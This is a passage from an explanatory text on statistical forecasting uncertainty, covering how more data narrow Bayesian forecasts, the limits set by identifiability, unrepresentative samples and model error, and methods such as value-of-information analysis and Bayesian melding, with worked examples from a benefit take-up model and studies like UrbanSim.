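*Covariance-Informed Subspace* (2026) gives a similar two-peaked example, and another in which noisy data are implausible under the prior. Some models rule out widening altogether. If measurements are normally distributed with a known variance $\sigma^2$, and the prior is normal with variance $\tau_0$, then *BAM* shows that the posterior variance after $N$ measurements is

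$$\frac{\sigma^2 \tau_0}{\sigma^2 + N\tau_0}$$

The measured values do not appear in the formula, so in this model no result, however surprising, can widen the belief.

### How fast the spread narrows

In the household model, the sum of the two beta parameters, $t = a + b$, measures how much information the forecaster has. Observing $m$ more households multiplies the expected parameter variance by

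$$\frac{t}{t+m}$$

For the town, $t$ is 22, so 22 more households should halve the parameter part of the forecast variance, from 10,510 to 5,255. The chance part stays at 231 on average. The expected total variance is 5,486, or a standard deviation of about 74 claimants instead of 104.

| Additional households observed | Standard deviation from the parameter | Standard deviation from chance | Standard deviation of the forecast |
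|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102.5 | 15.2 | 103.6 |
| 22 | 72.5 | 15.2 | 74.1 |
| 66 | 51.3 | 15.2 | 53.5 |
| 198 | 32.4 | 15.2 | 35.8 |
| 978 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 21.5 |
| 9,978 | 4.8 | 15.2 | 15.9 |

(Each figure is the square root of an expected variance.)

Observing the first 22 households reduces the forecast's standard deviation by about 30, and observing the last 9,000 reduces it by less than 6. If the forecaster had observed 2,000 households from the start, and 800 of them had taken up the benefit, the posterior would be Beta(801, 1201) and the forecast's standard deviation would be 19, already close to the minimum of about 15 that chance alone produces.

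Once $m$ is much larger than $t$, the factor $t/(t+m)$ is nearly proportional to $1/m$. This is the usual rate for statistical models, where the parameter variance after $n$ observations is roughly proportional to $1/n$. The standard deviation is then roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

The rate holds only if the model is right and has a fixed number of parameters that the data can identify. The likelihood must change smoothly with the parameters, and their true values must not lie at the edge of the possible range. The prior must not exclude the true values, but if it allows them, its influence fades as data accumulate. Ergun and colleagues use a prior that has the weight of two observations, and calculate that moving its mean from 0.1 to 0.9 changes the prediction after 31 outcomes by only 0.05.

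The observations must also be at least nearly independent, and social data often are not. Suppose that take-up probabilities differ between towns with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the forecaster knows nothing else about average take-up. Complete records from one other town, however large, would leave the council's forecast with a standard deviation of about 72 claimants. Records from hundreds of other towns would reduce it to about 52, while a sample of only 200 households from the council's own town would reduce it to about 38.

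### Long forecasts need long records

Forecasts of growth become much more sensitive to parameter error as they reach further ahead. Let $x_t$ be the logarithm of some quantity in year $t$, such as the average rent in a city. Each year it grows by an unknown mean $\mu$ plus a random shock:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \mu + \varepsilon_t$$

The shocks are independent, with a mean of zero and a variance $\sigma^2$ that the forecaster knows. With $n$ years of growth data, the best estimate of $\mu$ is the average yearly growth. Under a flat prior its posterior variance is $\sigma^2/n$. The value $T$ years after the last observation will be

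$$x_{n+T} = x_n + T\mu + \sum_{i=1}^{T} \varepsilon_{n+i}$$

An error in $\mu$ enters $T$ times, always in the same direction, so it contributes a variance of $T^2\sigma^2/n$. The future shocks partly cancel, and their variances add up to $T\sigma^2$. Therefore

$$\frac{\text{parameter variance}}{\text{chance variance}} = \frac{T^2\sigma^2/n}{T\sigma^2} = \frac{T}{n}$$

The two are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back. The table shows the standard deviations for 20 years of data and yearly shocks of 2 per cent. (They are in hundredths of a unit of the logarithm, which are close to percentages when small.)

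| Years ahead | From the parameter | From chance | Total | Parameter's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 20% |
| 20 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 50% |
| 50 | 22.4 | 14.1 | 26.5 | 71% |

Doubling the record to 40 years would hardly change the one-year forecast but would reduce the standard deviation of the 50-year forecast from 26.5 to 21.2. A better estimate of $\mu$ requires a longer record. Monthly figures for the same 20 years would not help, because average growth depends only on the first and last values.

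In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived the same dependence on $T$ and $n$ for the costs of technologies such as transistors and solar panels. They tested it on 53 technologies by forecasting up to 20 years ahead from past dates, using only the five most recent yearly changes in cost for each forecast. At 20 years, the parameter variance in the formula is four times the chance variance. The actual errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for correlation between successive shocks. However, they had dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, because their costs showed no statistically significant fall over the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have known.

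### Data that miss the parameter

More data narrow a forecast only if they provide information about the parameters that drive the outcome. A parameter is identifiable if the available kind of data could in principle determine its value. In the two-stage version of the town, a person hears about the benefit with probability $a$ and then claims it with probability $c$. Records of claims identify the product $ac$, but not $a$ or $c$ separately. A forecast of next year's claims under unchanged conditions doesn't need the separate values, because the number of claims depends only on the product.

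But suppose the council plans to write to every household, so that all of them hear about the benefit. The expected number of claimants is then $1000c$. Even if the council knew from unlimited records that $ac$ was exactly 0.4, $c$ could be anything from 0.4 (if everyone had already heard) to 1 (if everyone who had heard claimed). With independent uniform priors for $a$ and $c$, the standard deviation of the forecast stays at about 173 claimants however many claims the council records. If the council asks 200 households whether they have heard of the benefit and 160 have, the standard deviation falls to about 24.

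Existing data only weakly constrain many parameters that are identifiable in principle, and collecting more of the same data may be an inefficient remedy. For normally distributed measurements that each combine several unknown quantities, *Overabundant Information and Learning Traps* (2018) proves that another measurement never increases the variance of the quantity of interest. It also proves that each repeat of the same kind of measurement reduces that variance by less than the one before.

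### An experiment with abandoned houses

Srikrishnan and Keller (2018), in *Small increases in agent-based model complexity can result in large increases*, measured how much data it takes to fit a small agent-based model. Their model describes a riverside settlement where people abandon their homes because of floods. In a "perfect model" experiment, they generated artificial data from a model with known parameter values, then tried to recover those values by fitting.

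Each year, the household on an occupied parcel of land leaves with the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 r + \beta_2 v)}}$$

Here $r$ is the frequency of floods on the parcel over the previous ten years, and $v$ is the share of neighbouring parcels that were vacant at the start of the year. A vacant parcel gets a new occupant with probability $\alpha$. The true values were $\beta_0 = -6$, $\beta_1 = 20$, $\beta_2 = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. A household with no recent floods and no vacant neighbours has a 0.25 per cent chance of leaving in a given year. One flood in the past ten years raises the chance to 1.8 per cent, and so does having half the neighbouring parcels vacant. Both together raise it to 12 per cent. A simpler model with three parameters left out the effect of neighbours.

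Srikrishnan and Keller fitted both models by MCMC to records of 25, 50 or 100 parcels over 10, 25 or 50 years. The individual data showed which parcels were vacant each year, while the aggregated data gave only the total number vacant. The priors reflected a rough idea of plausible behaviour and were deliberately not centred on the true values.

With aggregated data, the posterior for the flood coefficient $\beta_1$ stayed close to its prior even with 100 parcels over 50 years. Individual data narrowed it much more. But with only 25 parcels, the data did not constrain the four-parameter model even after 50 years. Adding parcels generally helped more than adding years. One likely reason is that parcels at different heights flood at different rates, which makes the effect of floods easier to see. Another is that a house, once abandoned, usually stays empty for decades and provides little further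 information about why people leave.

Several parameters could compensate for one another. In the posterior, the flood and neighbour coefficients had a correlation of −0.66, because a strong response to floods with a weak response to neighbours produces a record similar to that of the reverse combination. The probability of refilling a vacant parcel had a correlation of 0.73 with both $\beta_0$ and $\beta_2$, since faster refilling can hide more frequent departures. The true values had a fairly low density even in the posterior from the largest individual data set. Srikrishnan and Keller attribute this partly to chance, because the same parameter values can produce very different histories and each fit used only one history.

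The simpler model needed less data to constrain its parameters, but it fitted badly. It left out the effect of neighbours leaving, so the fit attributed those departures to floods and exaggerated the response to them. The model overestimated the number of abandoned parcels in later years. A modeller who looked only at the width of the posterior would have preferred this model and become more confident in the wrong rule as the data accumulated.

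The data could also show whether neighbours mattered at all. Srikrishnan and Keller compared the models using Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one model than under the other, after averaging over each model's parameters. Individual data on 50 or 100 parcels gave at least strong evidence for the neighbour effect, even with ten years of records, while aggregated data gave essentially none, even with 50 years. Part of this difference may come from the likelihoods, which had to differ between the two kinds of data. Still, many modellers have to fit agent-based models to published totals, which may not reveal whether such an effect exists.

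### Estimating the benefit of data in advance

A council would like to know what a study is worth before paying for it. The expected value of sample information is the average improvement that a study of a given design would bring. If the aim is a precise forecast, the improvement is the reduction in variance, and the forecaster can estimate it by simulation:

1. Draw a parameter set from the current posterior.
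2. Simulate the data that the study would collect if those values were true.
3. Refit the model to the existing and simulated data together.
4. Record the variance of the new forecast distribution.
5. Repeat many times, average the recorded variances, and subtract the average from the current variance.

If a survey of 22 more households finds $k$ that claim, refitting gives Beta($9+k$, $35-k$). The parameter part of the forecast variance is then between 3,616 and 5,556, depending on $k$. The average is 5,255, which matches the formula. The current value is 10,510, so every possible result of this survey would narrow the forecast substantially.

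Refitting a large simulation model thousands of times is rarely practical. Strong, Brennan and Oakley (2013), in *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information*, observe that this had limited the method to a few published examples in health economics, and they propose using regression instead. The forecaster keeps the existing runs, simulates one study result from each run's parameter values, and fits a regression that predicts each run's outcome from its study result. The fitted values estimate the posterior mean for each possible result, so their variance estimates the expected reduction in the forecast's variance without any refitting.

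In the town, the regression would be a straight line. Each extra claimant in the survey raises the forecast by 1000/44, or about 23 claimants, and the number of claimants in the survey has a variance of 10.174. The expected reduction is therefore

$$\left(\frac{1000}{44}\right)^2 \times 10.174 \approx 5{,}255$$

The shortcut requires a few numbers that summarise all the information the study provides about the parameters. If there are several such numbers, the regression needs a predictor for each, according to *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*. Because the method takes little computation, researchers can compare many designs. *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* evaluates 24 possible trials of an online programme for keeping weight off, with 3,000 simulated results for each.

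Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019), in *Value of Information*, used the regression method to plan data collection for estimating how many men who have sex with men in London had undiagnosed HIV in 2012. They considered extending two surveys. One had tested 85 men who had attended sexual health clinics, and the other 945 men at selected venues. The value of extending each survey depended heavily on whether the model also used clinic records. Using those records required strong assumptions about the men who had not taken a test.

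| | With clinic records and strong assumptions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of undiagnosed cases | 804 | 5,149 |
| Current standard deviation | 320 | 3,280 |
| More useful survey | Venues | Clinics |
| Expected result of extending it | 279 with 1,000 more men | 2,184 with 500 more men |

(The last row gives the square root of the expected variance.)

A clinic survey of realistic size would have made no noticeable difference under the strong assumptions, but it was much the better choice without them. A survey can at most determine the exact value of the parameter it measures, so even an unlimited clinic survey would have left a standard deviation of about 1,800 from the other parameters.

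Jackson and colleagues then weighed the benefit against the cost, about £17 per participant in the clinic survey. For a health authority willing to pay £5,000 to reduce the standard deviation by 500 from its current level, the best extension was 166 people. That number rose to 315 if the authority would pay twice as much for the same improvement, and fell to 81 if it would pay half as much.

### Individual lives

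Knowing $\theta$ exactly would barely improve the forecast for a single household, because most of the uncertainty about its outcome comes from chance. A better forecast would require information about that household. Research on predicting individual lives shows how much such information helps.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the error of such predictions into two parts. With $X$ for everything recorded about a person, $Y$ for the outcome and $\hat f(X)$ for the prediction,

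$$\mathrm{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + \mathrm{E}\big[(\hat f(X) - \mathrm{E}[Y \mid X])^2\big]$$

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people with identical records. Learning error is the difference between the prediction and the true average for those people. Adding more cases reduces only the learning error. Recording more about each person reduces the irreducible error but can increase learning error because there are more relationships to estimate.

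Lundberg and colleagues studied families from the Fragile Families Challenge, which is described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). In this competition, 160 teams used survey data from birth to age nine to predict six outcomes for American children and their families at age 15. Accuracy was low on the $R^2$ scale, where 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports best scores of about 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades, and no more than 0.06 for the other four outcomes.

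To find out why, Lundberg's team interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had much higher or lower grades than the best model predicted. Some of the unexpected grades followed events after the child turned nine. One girl's father died and her mother became depressed, and the girl eventually dropped out of school. A boy with a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 got 1.75 in a term when he attended online school from the basement, where he often played video games. In other cases the survey had missed something important, such as an elderly neighbour who got a girl ready for school every morning.

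The interviewed families were not a random sample, so researchers cannot use the interviews to estimate how much each cause contributes. Adding questions to the survey is also difficult. It already had 12,942 variables for only 2,121 children in the training data, and the researchers found no small set of further questions in the interviews that would have improved the forecasts for most families.

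The competition covered only six outcomes, which might have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 484 outcomes from the same survey, fitting up to 15,160 models for each. The median $R^2$ was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of outcomes the chosen model was no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, including height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Even so, the complex models usually improved very little on a regression with a single variable.

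Low scores do not prove that lives are inherently unpredictable. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that larger data sets with more informative variables might still make some outcomes predictable. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026), by Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, reports on a Dutch competition that has since tested this with far more people. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some could train their models on government registers covering about four million people. The others used a survey whose training data included known outcomes for 987 people.

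The competition scored models by F1, which is high only if a model identifies most of the people who have a child and raises few false alarms. The best survey model scored 0.76 and the best register model 0.59. This was partly because births were more common in the survey sample, but the survey model also had smaller errors when the researchers tested both on the same people. Its main advantage was that the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. A model that used only those answers scored 0.64.

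The register model improved only marginally beyond about 100,000 training cases, and the survey model beyond about 1,000, so more people would not have helped much. To estimate the best score a model could reach, Sivak and colleagues simulated chance in conception, pregnancy and contraceptive failure for people whose intentions were fully known. The maximum was between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey and between 0.88 and 0.96 for the registers, depending on how many births result from contraceptive failure. The real models scored well below these limits, so missing information, imperfect methods or other kinds of chance must explain the gap.

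An error in the forecast rate can affect the total number of parents far more than chance does. About 15 per cent of the 5.9 million residents in the age group, or roughly 880,000 people, had a child in those three years. If couples' outcomes were independent given the birth rate, chance would give that total a standard deviation of only about 1,200. An error of one percentage point in the forecast rate would change the forecast total by 59,000.

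## When the model itself is wrong

More data narrow a forecast on average, but the proof of this assumes that the model is correct. In the town's model, households never lose the form or move away, and no value of the take-up probability can make up for such omissions. The error that remains at the best value is model error. *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) calls a model "inexact" if no parameter values can make it equal to the real system for all inputs, which surely includes every simulation of a society.

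O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, a set of lecture slides, writes an observation $z_i$, made under conditions $x_i$ such as a certain month or place, as

$$z_i = \eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the model's output, $\varepsilon_i$ is the measurement error, and $\delta$ is the model error. Because $\delta$ depends on the conditions, a model can be nearly right in one month or place and badly wrong in another. A forecaster who leaves out $\delta$ has to attribute every discrepancy to the parameters or to measurement error.

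### Confidence in the wrong number

Suppose the council wants to know how many of its 1,000 households will have claimed a year after the benefit starts. In its model, each household that has not yet claimed has the same probability $h$ of claiming each month. In reality, half of the households have never heard of the benefit and will not claim, and each of the others has a probability of 0.2 of claiming each month until it does.

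On average, 10 per cent of all households claim in the first month, so the model fits that month perfectly with $h = 0.1$. It then forecasts $1000(1 - 0.9^{12})$, or 718 claimants by the end of the year. The true average is $500(1 - 0.8^{12})$, or 466. The table shows what happens if the forecaster starts with a uniform prior for $h$ and collects first-month records from increasing numbers of similar households, a tenth of which claim.

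| Households observed for one month | 95% forecast interval for the year |
|---|---|
| 20 | 310 to 990 |
| 200 | 560 to 860 |
| 20,000 | 690 to 750 |

Only the smallest study gives an interval that contains 466. The two larger studies narrow the forecast without moving it closer to the true value.

Longer records help more, although they cannot make the model right. *Inference for misspecified models* gives the general result for maximum-likelihood estimates, which choose the parameter value that makes the data most probable. If the data come from a distribution $g$ that the model cannot reproduce, the estimates converge on the value that minimises

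$$\int g(y)\, \log \frac{g(y)}{p(y \mid \theta)}\, dy$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and grows as they move apart. The posterior usually concentrates on the same least-bad value, provided that the prior allows it and no other value does equally well. For the council's model, the least-bad value depends on how many months the records cover:

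| Months of records | Least-bad monthly probability | Forecast for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 718 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 676 |
| 6 | 0.076 | 613 |
| 12 | 0.056 | 499 |

Claims slow down as fewer informed households are left to claim, but a model with a constant probability can only average the busy and quiet months. Even with a full year of records, the model gives 499 instead of 466.

Bayes' theorem cannot reveal this error, since it only compares parameter values within the model. The forecaster has to check the fitted model against the data. Fitted to three months of records, the model predicts about 90, 82 and 74 claims per 1,000 households in those months, while the true averages are 100, 80 and 64. That difference could easily go unnoticed in a study of 200 households but would be clear in one of 20,000. A forecaster with enough data to make the posterior so narrow could therefore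 also detect the error by checking the monthly pattern and not just the total.

### The simple machine

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied the problem in 2014 with an example that has a single parameter. A machine turns effort $x$ into work. Its simulator says that the work is $\beta x$, where $\beta$ is the machine's efficiency at very low effort, and the true efficiency is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, and produces

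$$\zeta(x) = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}$$

O'Hagan fits the straight line to noisy observations of the curve without allowing for model error. The table gives the posterior mean of $\beta$ for three ranges of effort, with the posterior standard deviation in brackets.

| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
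| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the true value is 3 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and nearly 7 with 91. For efforts of 2 to 6, the distance grows from 5 standard deviations to 17. The estimate of 0.656 in the first column is accurate only by luck, because more data from that range would lower it to 0.605.

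The limits differ because the real machine's output per unit of effort falls from 0.65 near zero to 0.50 at an effort of 6. Fitting a line through the origin gives the most weight to the largest efforts, where friction matters most.

The wrong value of $\beta$ can still give better predictions than the true one. At an effort of 6, the real machine produces 3.0 units of work, and the line fitted to efforts of up to 4 predicts 3.4. Someone who put the true efficiency into the same simulator would predict 3.9, because the fitted value makes up for part of the friction that the simulator leaves out. Similarly, in the simple model of abandoned houses, an exaggerated response to floods made up for the missing effect of neighbours. A modeller who treats a fitted parameter as a fact about behaviour, and uses it in another model or for a new policy, loses this compensation.

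O'Hagan's other example is closer to forecasting an epidemic or a wave of applications. An object in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools. The simulator produces the right general shape but uses the wrong formula for cooling. With 91 observations from early in the warming, it predicts a peak of 19.4 (standard deviation 1.6) at time 5.0 (standard deviation 0.5). The real peak is 12.2 at time 2.2. When the observations extend past the peak, the estimated time is much closer, at 2.52, but its standard deviation is only 0.04, so the forecaster would still be almost certain of a wrong answer.

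### Unrepresentative samples and changing rules

A forecast can also fail when its behavioural rules are right but its data are unrepresentative. In the town's pilot, suppose again that 6 of the 10 households with children claimed and 2 of the 10 without. If only a fifth of the town's households have children, these rates imply $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.28$, or 280 claimants, whereas the pilot's overall rate of 40% suggests 400. A pilot of 20,000 households, half of them with children, would still suggest 400. The forecaster can correct for this by weighting the two groups to match the town, but only if someone recorded which households had children.

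Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues measured such an error in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021). One survey recruited respondents through Facebook and received about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021 it overestimated the share of American adults with at least one dose of a Covid-19 vaccine by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks overestimated it by 14 points. A panel run by Axios and Ipsos had only about 1,000 responses a week, but it followed better survey practice and gave reliable estimates.

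An identity explains how a survey can be so large and so wrong. If $n$ of $N$ people respond, the error in the estimated share is exactly

$$\rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across the whole population between responding and being vaccinated, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of vaccination status, here about 0.49. With some 250 million adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32, so a correlation of about 0.011 is enough to produce an error of 17 points. If the respondents had been a random sample, the standard error would have been 0.1 points. Bradley and colleagues show that the survey could be no more accurate than a random sample of ten people.

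If the likelihood treated all 250,000 responses as random draws, even a correct simulation of vaccination would produce a narrow and wrong forecast. A forecaster could fix this by improving recruitment or modeling who responds, but not by changing the simulation's rules for who gets vaccinated.

Rules can also change after the forecaster collects the data. With records of 2,000 households, 800 of which claimed, the town's forecast has a standard deviation of 19 claimants. If the government then shortens the form and take-up rises to 0.5, the average outcome becomes 500, about 5 standard deviations above the forecast, even though the model and the sample were both right at the time of collection.

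Draper (2006) argues that a routine "objective" prior is not enough to produce well-calibrated forecasts when the forecaster expects the future process to differ from the past one. The forecaster has to put the expected change into the model. For the town's forecast, one could add a random shift in take-up between the survey and the forecast year, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.05. This raises the forecast's standard deviation from 19 claimants to about 53, and a larger original survey would hardly reduce it. Records from many years would, because they would show how much take-up usually shifts.

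### Adding a term for model error

The most direct remedy is to keep $\delta$ in the equation and estimate it. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian process prior, a distribution over smooth curves centred on zero. The data then determine both the parameters and the shape of the error. Modellers have used the idea for social simulations too. *Calibrating a Stochastic Agent Based Model Using Quantile-based Emulation* (2017), for instance, includes a systematic-error term when fitting an agent-based model to an epidemic.

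For the simple machine, the posterior for $\beta$ becomes much broader and no longer gets worse with more data, but it still misses 0.65. With data on efforts between 0 and 4, the prediction at an effort of 1.5 is good and improves with more data. The prediction at 6 is acceptable but does not improve with more data, and predictions further out are worse because the data contain no information about the error in that region.

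The underlying trouble is that the data cannot separate the parameter from the error. If $r(x)$ is the real curve, then for any value of $\theta$ at all, the error term

$$\delta(x) = r(x) - \eta(x, \theta)$$

makes the model match reality perfectly. Unlimited data would reveal $r(x)$ within the observed range, but not how much of it belongs to $\theta$. The prior has to decide. *Uncertainty quantification*, another set of slides on the same machine, calls the error term an appealing but flawed idea.

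O'Hagan recommends building knowledge about the model's error into the error term. Friction causes no loss at zero effort and more as effort rises, so one can require $\delta$ to start flat at zero and then slope downwards. The more the forecaster knows about the error, the better the chance of learning the true parameter. Predicting beyond the data also requires knowing how the error behaves where nobody has observed it. In the council's model of monthly claims, the equivalent would be knowing that some households never hear about benefits, though a forecaster who knew that would probably include it in the model itself.

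### Bayesian melding

Bayesian melding, the method behind the HIV projections for Uganda, can also estimate model error. Statisticians first developed it to estimate how fast whale populations were growing, according to *Probabilistic Projections of HIV Prevalence*. Ševčíková, Raftery and Waddell (2007), in *Assessing uncertainty in urban simulations using Bayesian melding*, extended it to agent-based models with random outcomes.

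The method needs a starting date in the past, a "present" date with observed outcomes, and a future date. For a model that forecasts the number of households in each zone of a city, the steps are:

1. Draw $I$ parameter sets from the prior.
2. Run the model with each set from the starting date to the present.
3. Compare the results with the observed numbers, and estimate the average error and the variance of the errors around it.
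4. Give each run a weight in proportion to the likelihood of the observed numbers.
5. Continue each run to the future date, add the estimated average error to its results, and surround each result with a normal distribution that has the estimated error variance.
6. Combine these distributions according to the weights.

In symbols, the method models the observed number in zone $k$ as

$$y_k = \mu_{ik} + a + \varepsilon_{ik}, \qquad \varepsilon_{ik} \sim N(0, \sigma_i^2)$$

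where $\mu_{ik}$ is the expected number according to run $i$'s parameters, $a$ is the average error, or bias, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is the remaining error in that zone. If run $i$ forecasts $\Psi_{ik}$ for the future date, and the weights $w_i$ add up to one, the forecast distribution for the zone is

$$p(\Psi_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{I} w_i\, N(\hat a + \Psi_{ik},\ \hat\sigma_i^2)$$

An ordinary posterior forecast would include the weights and the runs, but not the added bias and variance. Those two terms represent the model's error on the one occasion when someone could check it.

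The weights on different runs can be extremely uneven. When the forecaster estimates each run's error variance, $\sigma_i^2$, from the same $K$ zones used to weight the runs, the weight is proportional to $\sigma_i^{-K}$. With 295 zones, a run whose error variance is 1 per cent higher than another's gets less than a quarter of the other's weight, and one whose variance is 10 per cent higher gets less than a millionth. The formula probably exaggerates these differences, because it assumes that errors in different zones are independent, which is doubtful for neighbouring zones. Even if almost all the weight goes to the run with the smallest error variance, the forecast still includes that variance, so it does not collapse to a point.

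### The test in Eugene

Ševčíková and her co-authors tested the method on Eugene and Springfield in Oregon with UrbanSim, a model in which simulated households choose homes, businesses choose premises and developers decide what to build. They started the model in 1980 and compared its household numbers for 1994 with the observed ones. Then they forecast the number of households in each of 295 zones for 2000 and checked the forecasts against the actual numbers.

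Ševčíková and colleagues also made plug-in forecasts by repeating the run with different random numbers. The resulting distributions were too narrow, so actual numbers fell outside the intervals more often than the stated probabilities implied. The melding intervals were well calibrated.

In *Uncertain benefits*, a later study of a Seattle viaduct, Ševčíková, Raftery and Waddell (2011) summarise their test and add that variation in the inputs and the random seed accounted for little of the uncertainty. Most of it must therefore have come from the error term. In the town example, by contrast, one poorly known parameter causes 98 per cent of the variance. The difference makes sense if the data had already determined UrbanSim's parameters fairly well, as the large German survey did for MikroSim. Further parameter draws would then add little, and an analysis limited to parameters and seeds would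 have missed most of the uncertainty.

The test is good evidence because the forecasts covered a later date than the data used to fit the error, but it is only one test. The 295 zones belong to one urban area and shared one local economy over the same six years, so they are far from 295 independent trials. If a large employer had closed in 1996, the outcomes in many zones could have fallen outside their intervals together.

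Melding also takes several hundred runs of the model and requires known values for all the outputs at an intermediate date, as Wang and Kockelman (2018) point out in *A Comparison of Methods for Anticipating and Understanding Uncertainty of Outputs*. This may be one reason modellers still often report the spread of repeated runs. *Ireland in 2057* (2025), a microsimulation of the Irish population, uses the average and dispersion of five runs. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulated societies, reports variation between independent runs for several of its case studies. These figures measure chance variation and do not show how far the forecast is likely to be from the outcome.

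### Carrying past errors forward

The Eugene forecast applied errors measured over 14 years to a date six years later. Planners need forecasts for several decades, over which errors are likely to grow. Ševčíková, Simonson and Jensen (2015), in *Assessing and integrating uncertainty into land-use forecasting*, addressed this growth in errors in the official forecast for the Seattle region, which had 3.78 million people. As far as they knew, no metropolitan planning organisation had previously included an uncertainty assessment in an official land-use forecast.

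They ran UrbanSim from 2000 to 2010 and compared its results with the 2010 records for 938 zones. They compared the square roots of the counts, because errors tend to be larger in larger zones and the square root makes their variance roughly constant. To estimate how quickly the errors grew, they made the same comparison for 2006 and 2008 and took the median growth over several runs that differed in parameters, data or model structure. The final forecast ran from the actual situation in 2010 to 2040, so they used the variance measured after ten years for its first ten years and added twenty years of growth.

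| Quantity | Error variance after 10 years | Growth per year | Implied variance after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 7.8 | 0.4 | 15.8 |
| Population | 37.1 | 3.9 | 115.1 |
| Jobs | 52.8 | 2.2 | 96.8 |

(All variances are on the square-root scale.)

For a zone with a forecast of 2,500 households, the square root is 50. An error variance of 7.8 gives a standard deviation of 2.8 and a 95 per cent interval from about 1,980 to 3,080 households. After 30 years, the standard deviation is 4.0 and the interval runs from about 1,780 to 3,340.

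The growth rate is the weak point. It comes from three years of observation between 2006 and 2010, a period that included a severe housing crash, and the forecast extends it for decades. Nobody can check the forecast before 2040, although researchers can use records for 2020 and 2030 to see whether errors are growing faster than expected.

The intervals also leave out any error in the regional totals of households and jobs, which would affect all the zones. UrbanSim distributes these totals across the region, but they come from a separate economic forecast, and Ševčíková and colleagues treated them as given. If the region grows much faster than expected, most zones will probably exceed their forecasts together.

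Errors shared by a few neighbouring zones had a measurable effect on the intervals. The team calculated intervals for 18 large areas both by adding up separate random errors for the small zones and by measuring the model's error for the large areas directly. Adding up the errors gave somewhat narrower intervals because it let them cancel out, even though they tend to go in the same direction. The team preferred the direct method.

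The official forecast used a single run because of the Eugene result and the long computing time. The researchers checked it against six runs with different seeds. The extra runs changed the width of the interval in only a few zones, especially for jobs, and the researchers suggest that a few repetitions might be worthwhile.

Past errors predict future errors better for some models than for others. The council's model with a constant monthly probability, fitted to the first month, overestimates total claims by 27 households after three months and 100 after six. Extending that trend in a straight line predicts an error of 245 after a year, close to the actual 252. But a straight line through the errors at six and twelve months predicts an error of 557 after two years, well above the actual 423, because by then the model has few households left that it could wrongly count as claiming. A forecaster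 with only the first month's data would have measured an error of zero, since the model was fitted to that month.

The model's error is hardest to estimate for a new policy. If the council plans to write to every household for the first time, it has no past forecast errors from when letters were sent, and the error measured without letters may be far too small or too large.

### The argument from structural error

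Frigg, Bradley, Du and Smith, in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), argue that for nonlinear models the problem may be beyond repair. (In a nonlinear model, effects are not proportional to causes.) Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model of a complex system nearly always differs in structure from the system itself, so it would be slightly wrong even with the best parameter values.
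2. In a nonlinear model, a slight difference in structure can grow until the forecast distribution bears little resemblance to the correct one.
3. If the structure is right, a forecaster can allow for an uncertain starting point by running the model from many starting points. If the structure is wrong, this does not help, because every run uses the same wrong rule.
4. The forecaster does not know the right structure, and so cannot calculate how far the probabilities are off.
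5. People who bet or plan on badly wrong probabilities can expect heavy losses.
6. Therefore, the probabilities from such a model are not a sound basis for decisions unless there is separate evidence that they are reliable.

Their example is a fish population, measured as a share $p$ of the most the pond can hold. The model says that next year's share is $4p(1-p)$. The true rule is almost the same. With $q = p(1-p)$, it works out as

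$$p_{\text{next}} = 4q - 0.08\,q\,(1-4q)$$

The correction is never larger than 0.005. If both rules start from a share of 0.3, they give:

| Years ahead | Model | True rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

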